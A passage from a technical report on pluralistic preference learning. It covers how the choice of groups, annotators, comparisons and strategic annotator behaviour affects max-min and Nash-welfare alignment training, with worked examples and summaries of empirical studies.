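which is highest at $s = 1/(k+1)$. Group 1 gets its favorite response half of the time when group 2 is whole, a third of the time when group 2 is split in two, and a tenth of the time when it is split in nine. Nobody's preferences have changed. Similarly, if every country counts as one group, ten small countries with the same views have ten times the weight of one large country, whatever their populations.

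Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that the versions of Nash's solution that treat two parties unequally are exactly those produced by replicating the parties in the equal version. So choosing how many groups to list in the Nash solution amounts to choosing their weights.

Weighting groups equally also gives them a reason to stay divided. If three parties share a fixed sum, the Nash solution gives each of them a third. If two of them merge and count as one party, they get half between them, or a quarter each. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, find that forming a coalition is unprofitable in pure bargaining like this, though it can be profitable in other situations. If a developer announced that it would maximize an equally weighted product, organizations with similar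 views would do better to register separately.

The obvious repair is to weight each group by its share $w_g$ of the population:

$$\prod_g V_g^{\,w_g}$$

Splitting a group into identical halves now splits its weight too, so the result does not change. But if group 2 is 10% of the population, it gets its favorite response only 10% of the time, compared with half the time under equal weights. That share may be reasonable, but it gives up the extra protection for minorities that was one reason to treat groups equally. Wu and Bodhwani note that protecting minorities, reproducing how common each view is, and raising the worst-off group's welfare may call for different weights.

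### How much demographic groups explain

If the members of a demographic group mostly agreed, the group's average would be a good guide to each member's views, and protecting the group would protect nearly all of its members. The ecological fallacy is inferring individuals' behavior from their group's average.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic labels improve predictions of individual judgments. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings of online comments by 5,002 people in the United States. Their baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. A second model added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. A third had the same extra layers but assigned annotators to them at random.

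Using real demographic groups gave no significant improvement over the baseline or random groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the score for women was 62.2 with the baseline, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random layers. The baseline had already learned from at least some of each person's own ratings, so the experiment shows only that demographics add little once a model has that information. They might still help predict a stranger's judgments, and combinations of traits might matter more than the single traits tested.

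In a later experiment that addressed both points, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 147,297 ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Some versions were also given the annotator's age, gender, race and education together. These details helped when the model was tested on new ratings from people in the training data, though an ID number for each person helped much more. When the test ratings came from new people, the demographic details gave almost no gain over the text alone.

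The details had helped by identifying individual people. Most of the improvement came from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, and there was no consistent gain for people who shared a common combination. However, Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than identification numbers did.

Two other studies point to differences that standard categories miss. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) found that demographics accounted for about 8% of the variance in people's judgments of whether tweets were sexist, and that the content of the tweets mattered most. That figure somewhat understates the role of demographics in disagreement, because much of the total variance comes from differences between tweets.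 In *Who and What?* (2026), how much annotators valued care, as scored by a questionnaire about moral intuitions, was the only annotator characteristic that mattered by itself in both models. Some of the other patterns appeared in only one half of the annotators, so a model fitted to one sample from a group may not describe another.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), in which 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rated 1,000 AI-generated images for harm. The study divided the agreement among each group's members by their agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was about 1.04 for people aged 18 to 27, but nearly 1.4 for black people of that age. Finer groups were not always more united. East Asian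 people aged 44 or over agreed less with one another than with outsiders, with a ratio of 0.83.

A difference between groups can be real and still be small compared with the differences within them, so these results conflict less than they appear to. In the image study, black raters gave a higher harm score than white raters with a probability of 0.57, one of the largest gaps between broad groups. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal spread, the gap would be a quarter of a standard deviation and, with groups of equal size, would account for less than 2% of the variance in scores.

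Small average gaps can still matter a great deal for particular content. Simulated safety reviews used panels of five raters per image. Out of 450 images in the bias category, panels of black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 as biased that panels of everyone else passed. A developer who used only the overall average would miss these cases.

In max-min training, the share of variance that group membership explains limits what equalizing group averages can achieve. If group membership explains 8% of the variance in how well a model's responses suit people, a policy that gave every group the same average but left the spread within groups unchanged would remove only that 8%. Most of the badly served people would be spread across all the groups. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which uses a language model to predict survey answers, found a similar benefit in representing differences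 within groups. Its predictions were closer to the real answers when the model generated several perspectives for each demographic group instead of one.

None of these studies asked people to choose between two chatbot responses for their own use. Groups could differ more or less than they did in these studies when their members need different things from an answer, as the language learners did in the tenancy example.

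### The case for broad, named groups

The main argument for broad groups is that people know which country they live in and often which communities they belong to, so they can organize, choose representatives and object when a model treats them badly. Laws against discrimination also already name many such groups. In contrast, people don't know which cluster a training run has put them in, and the cluster may have different members after the next run. The argument holds even if broad groups predict people's judgments poorly, because citizens of a country can disagree about almost everything and still have a claim to equal treatment as a country.

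That argument supports giving named groups a say, but the average reward is a poor measure of what a divided group wants. A country split evenly between two views does not necessarily want a response halfway between them. Wu and Bodhwani defend a more limited use of demographic traits, which is to define and audit a population without assuming that a group has one typical view.

Small groups also make it harder to identify the worst-off group from limited data. Suppose 1,000 people rate a model's responses, and every group is equally satisfied. With four equal groups, the lowest measured average will typically be about 0.07 standard deviations below the true average, purely by chance. With 100 groups of ten people, it will be about 0.8 standard deviations below. Max-min training on those 100 averages would mostly fit noise, and a different sample would produce a different worst-off group.

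Researchers often merge or drop small groups. Mohammadi and colleagues started with 266 combinations of traits, reduced them to 117 by replacing countries with five regions, and analyzed 56. They also removed 69 of their 725 annotators, including all three who identified as Middle Eastern, because too few others shared one of their traits. These steps made the estimates more reliable but left out some of the smallest minorities.

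Partial pooling is a less drastic remedy that keeps every group but pulls the estimate for a small group toward the estimate for a larger population. However, it makes a small group with unusual preferences look more typical than it is. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking questions on which groups agree, because a model with finely divided groups can produce false differences there and reinforce stereotypes.

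Privacy is a third reason to use broad groups. A dataset that records enough traits to define fine groups may also identify individuals, as in the experiment where unique combinations of traits worked like a name. The risk is greater for a group-conditioned policy, which needs the user's group labels whenever it answers, than for a max-min policy that treats all users alike and needs the labels only during training.

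A developer can combine the two approaches by training on a few broad groups and then auditing the result on finer ones. Volunteers could supply the extra details for the audit without the model receiving them. In the example at the start of this section, an audit by age and region would show that the policy trained on age groups gives every southerner nothing. The developer would still need to include enough old southerners in the audit to measure how they fare, and to decide who may speak for them.

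## How the choice of annotators and comparisons changes the result

After defining the groups, a developer has to recruit annotators to represent each one, decide how many comparisons each group supplies, and choose the prompts and responses to compare. Max-min and Nash-welfare training treat the annotators' choices as their group's preferences, so a mistake at this stage carries over into the group rewards.

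### Who speaks for a group

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between responses X and Y, and everyone always picks the one they like better. In group 1, 80% prefer X. In group 2, 60% prefer X, but only 40% of the annotators the developer recruits from that group do. The table shows the fitted rewards, with each group's less favored response set to zero.

| | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
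| Group 2, if the annotators were representative | 0.41 | 0 |
| Group 2, with the actual annotators | 0 | 0.41 |

With representative annotators, X is better for both groups and the max-min policy always answers X. With the actual annotators, the groups appear to conflict because group 2 seems to prefer Y. The max-min policy then answers Y 77% of the time, even though most members of both groups prefer X. The Nash-welfare policy gives each response half of the time. Pooled training would still favor X, which wins 60% of all comparisons, so the majority of group 2 would do better in this case if the developer ignored the group labels.

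Bad luck alone can produce such a sample. If the developer draws 25 members of group 2 at random, there is a 15% chance that most of them prefer Y. With 101 members, the chance is about 2%. But a larger sample doesn't help if the recruitment is skewed. Suppose half of group 2 is young, and that 20% of the young members and all of the older ones prefer X. If three quarters of the annotators are young, only 40% of them will prefer X, however many the developer hires. Giving the older annotators more weight would correct this, but the developer can't reweight for a trait it didn't record, such as a willingness to do paid tasks online.

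Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, measured how much the choice of people matters in practice. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations on personal values and others on controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

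The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. The topic also mattered, as zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask about anything, while claude-2 did the opposite. Some of this is noise, since even random samples of 100 people often differed on which of the top ten models was best.

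Kirk and colleagues then asked what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They used their UK and US samples, which they had matched to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. In four versions of the experiment, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from a national sample. In three others, they drew 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 or over. For each draw, they selected the model with the highest average rating among the people drawn. They then measured how the whole sample, and the people outside the favored group, had rated that model.

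Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average, and panels drawn from one group tended to pick models that served people outside that group worse. In the US sample, panels of 100 white people appeared to give better results for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but worse results for people who were not white.

No model came close to pleasing everyone. When US participants saw the most popular model beside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time. These figures measure agreement, and the experiment selected among finished models without training any. The draws also came from the same people whose ratings measured the result, which makes the larger draws look somewhat better than they should. The experiment is still direct evidence that recruiting from one group can hurt another.

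*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a newer and much larger dataset that covers fewer countries. Meta collected it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
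| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

The larger number of comparisons per person would help a method like MaxMin-RLHF, which has to infer each annotator's group from their choices. The overlap between annotators lets researchers see people disagree about the same responses, which is rarely possible with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts. Ten people are still too few to measure how a group splits on any one prompt. If the true split is 60/40, an estimate from ten people has a standard error of about 15 points.

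### How many comparisons each group supplies

In a pooled reward model, a group's influence grows with its share of the data. Separate reward models remove that effect, and so does the size correction in group-robust DPO, but a group with little data still gets a less accurate reward. Suppose two groups want opposite things and each truly values its favorite response at 1 and the other at 0. If group 2 compares the two responses 100 times, the 95% confidence interval for its fitted gap runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. If group 1's gap is known exactly, the max-min policy could then give group 1 between 36% and 59% of its range, depending on chance variation in group 2's answers.

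Because of this noise, a pessimistic method systematically favors the group with less data. Suppose group 1 supplies 1,000 comparisons, so that its interval runs from 0.86 to 1.14. A max-min version of the pessimistic method uses the lower end of each interval, which is 0.86 for group 1 and 0.56 for group 2. It therefore treats group 2 as having less to gain, and gives group 2 61% of its range and group 1 39% of its own range. The two groups' preferences are equally strong, so this difference arises only because group 2 answered fewer questions.

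More data for the worst-measured group is the natural remedy, but human labels cost money. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a welfare function to decide how to spend a labeling budget. They start with a set of personas, meaning written profiles of individuals, and a language model that predicts each persona's choices. The budget pays for true labels on some comparisons, and the model's predictions fill in the rest. What enters the welfare function is each persona's "supervision utility", a measure of how accurate that persona's training labels are:

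$$U_i(S) = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_{ij}$$

Here $S$ is the set of comparisons that receive true labels, $m$ is the number of prompts, and $e_{ij}$ is the error in the label for persona $i$'s choice on prompt $j$. The error is zero if the comparison is in $S$. Otherwise it is the expected squared difference between the predicted probability that the persona prefers the first response and the actual choice, written as 1 if the persona does prefer it and 0 if not. The method then chooses $S$ to maximize

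$$J(S) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho}}{\rho}$$

where $w_i$ is a persona's weight and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The exponent $\rho$ works like $\alpha$ in the power means, so $\rho = 1$ gives a weighted average and lower values favor personas with inaccurate labels. With $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which Ding and colleagues used in their experiments, the same small improvement counts about twice as much for a persona at 0.75 as for one at 0.90.

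They prove that the max-min rule is the limit as $\rho$ goes to $-\infty$. If exactly one way of spending the budget maximizes the lowest supervision utility, the method chooses it whenever $\rho$ is negative enough, whatever the weights. Their algorithm buys one label at a time, always the one with the largest estimated gain in $J$. It estimates these gains by comparing the first model's predictions with those of three stronger models, and it finds the exact optimum for these estimates.

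The main experiments used four collections of synthetic personas and obtained labels for 20% of the comparisons. A random tenth of the personas formed a target group, which got double weight in some runs. The table shows supervision utility, in percent, for the African collection.

| Labels | Average | Lowest tenth | Target group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
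| 20% bought at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Welfare method, equal weights, $\rho = 1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Welfare method, double weight for the target group, $\rho = -5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from finding the comparisons that the model predicts badly. Favoring badly represented personas adds little. With equal weights, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to −5 raised the lowest tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points across the four collections. Doubling the target group's weight had a much larger effect, but it helped people the researchers had picked at random.

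The method therefore acts on supervision, and it equalizes outcomes only if better labels lead to a better policy for the same people. Policies trained on labels from the 20% budget achieved 75% to 86% of the average gain in predictive accuracy that a full set of true labels would bring. But the welfare settings made little difference to these policies. In the two collections where the researchers varied the settings, doing so moved each accuracy measure for personas in the training data by at most 0.13 points, while the method beat random buying by at least 0.37 points. Ding and colleagues also state that their theory does not show that the best allocation of labels gives the best policy. Thirteen people who ranked some of the trained models' free-form answers preferred this method to random buying, but they judged how well each answer suited a synthetic written profile.

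The utility measure also has the same flaw as equal-loss training. An undecided persona looks badly represented even when the predictions are perfect. The method would allocate more of the budget to that persona, although another label from it is nearly random.

### Which responses people compare

Even with representative annotators and plenty of data, preference learning can miss a disagreement if the responses being compared don't reflect it. Suppose a religious group and a secular group compare answers to "I'm struggling with a loss", and every answer is secular. If both groups prefer the shorter answers equally strongly, their reward models will be identical. Every policy then scores the same for both groups, so the developer would report perfect equality, even though half of the users may have wanted an answer that mentions their faith.

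Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of gap is common. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. All of them leaned toward secular answers and toward individual self-expression over security, a combination that matched 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average.

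As a simple remedy, the researchers asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. A traditional answer appeared in 60% of these sets. To test whether this helps training, they used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answer that better expressed a given value. Models fine-tuned on independently written answers barely shifted toward that value, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also scored the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn values from varied answers, but not that people would like the trained models.

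Community Alignment uses these varied answers. Their drawback for pooled training is that they differ more from what the model would normally write. Oko and colleagues traced large losses of average utility to this kind of mismatch.

The result also depends on which responses are paired. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of standard training has no upper limit when developers do not draw both responses in a pair independently from the same distribution. Their proof builds a chain of responses for three equally common types of user. Each new response takes all the utility from the type that liked the previous response most and gives each of the other two types slightly less than half that amount. The table shows the first five responses for $\kappa = 4$.

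| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.260 |

Two of the three types gain at every step, so each response beats the one before it, winning between 50.5% and 53.3% of comparisons. If annotators almost always compare neighbors in the chain, the pooled reward model adds up these small wins and gives response 5 the highest score. Yet response 1 is better on average, and people choose it over response 5 in 56% of direct comparisons. Lengthening the chain can bring the last response's average utility arbitrarily close to zero.

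This is a worst case, but ordinary data collection can resemble it. A developer who compares each new model's answers with its predecessor's is also comparing neighbors in a chain. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here because it uses each pair's win rate separately, though it needs enough comparisons of rarely compared pairs to estimate those rates. Separate reward models would also solve the problem if each were trained on only one type of user, since neighboring comparisons are then enough to recover that type's true differences. If a group mixes the three types, the same chain can mislead its reward model, and max-min training would then protect the wrong preference.

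### When annotators answer strategically

Everything so far assumes that annotators answer honestly, and Zhong and colleagues state that their guarantees require this. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic welfare method is strategyproof, because both can reward dishonest answers.

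In the max-min example, each of the two annotators counts as a group, and each response has two features. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature, but answers every comparison as though the second made a response worse.

| | Response P | Response Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1, true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 1, reward fitted to the dishonest answers | 0 | 0.75 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

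With honest answers, the lower of the two annotators' rewards is 0.5 under P and 0.375 under Q, so the policy chooses P. With the dishonest answers, the lower reward under P drops to 0, so the policy switches to Q and annotator 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. If the policy can mix responses, it chooses Q 57% of the time, and annotator 1 still gains.

Whether an annotator benefits from exaggerating or understating a preference depends on the zero point from which the developer measures utility. If the developer measures each annotator's gain over the worse response, honest answers lead to Q a third of the time, and the same exaggeration reduces that to a seventh. Annotator 1 would then do better by choosing more randomly, which makes the preference look weaker.

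A group can also gain by misreporting its preferences under the Nash-welfare objective. In the version of the A, B, C example where the compromise, B, is worth 0.6 to each group, both objectives produce a policy that always answers B. If group 1's annotators answer as though B were worth only 0.45 to them, the Nash-welfare policy answers A 9% of the time and B the rest. This raises group 1's true value to 0.64 and lowers group 2's to 0.55. Group 1 gains slightly more from the same misreporting under the max-min objective, where its true value rises to 0.65 and group 2's falls to 0.52.

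Paid annotators may have little reason to do any of this. They usually don't know how the developer will combine their answers, and one person among thousands has little effect. The incentive is much stronger if a few organizations supply the comparisons for their own groups, because each organization then controls its group's entire reward.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ annotators, any fully strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best attainable average utility, or a fifth with five annotators. This is because, by a classic result about voting, a rule under which lying never helps a voter must, in essence, follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules.

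The proposed remedy leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. It fits a set of feature weights to each annotator's comparisons, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that scores best under those medians, with an allowance for estimation error. Suppose five annotators weight detail at −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. If the last annotator reports 300 instead of 3, the median stays at 0.5, while the average rises from 0.3 to 59.7. An annotator can move the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves the median away from what that annotator wants.

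The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, if the comparisons cover everything a policy might do. The proof also assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently, which is unrealistic for text because more detailed text is usually longer.

The remedy is also designed for average utility and no longer gives minorities special protection. If 80% of annotators want more detail and 20% want less, the median weight on detail is positive however much the 20% would suffer. Exaggerating has little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how far the extreme weights lie from the middle. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority sincerely objects.
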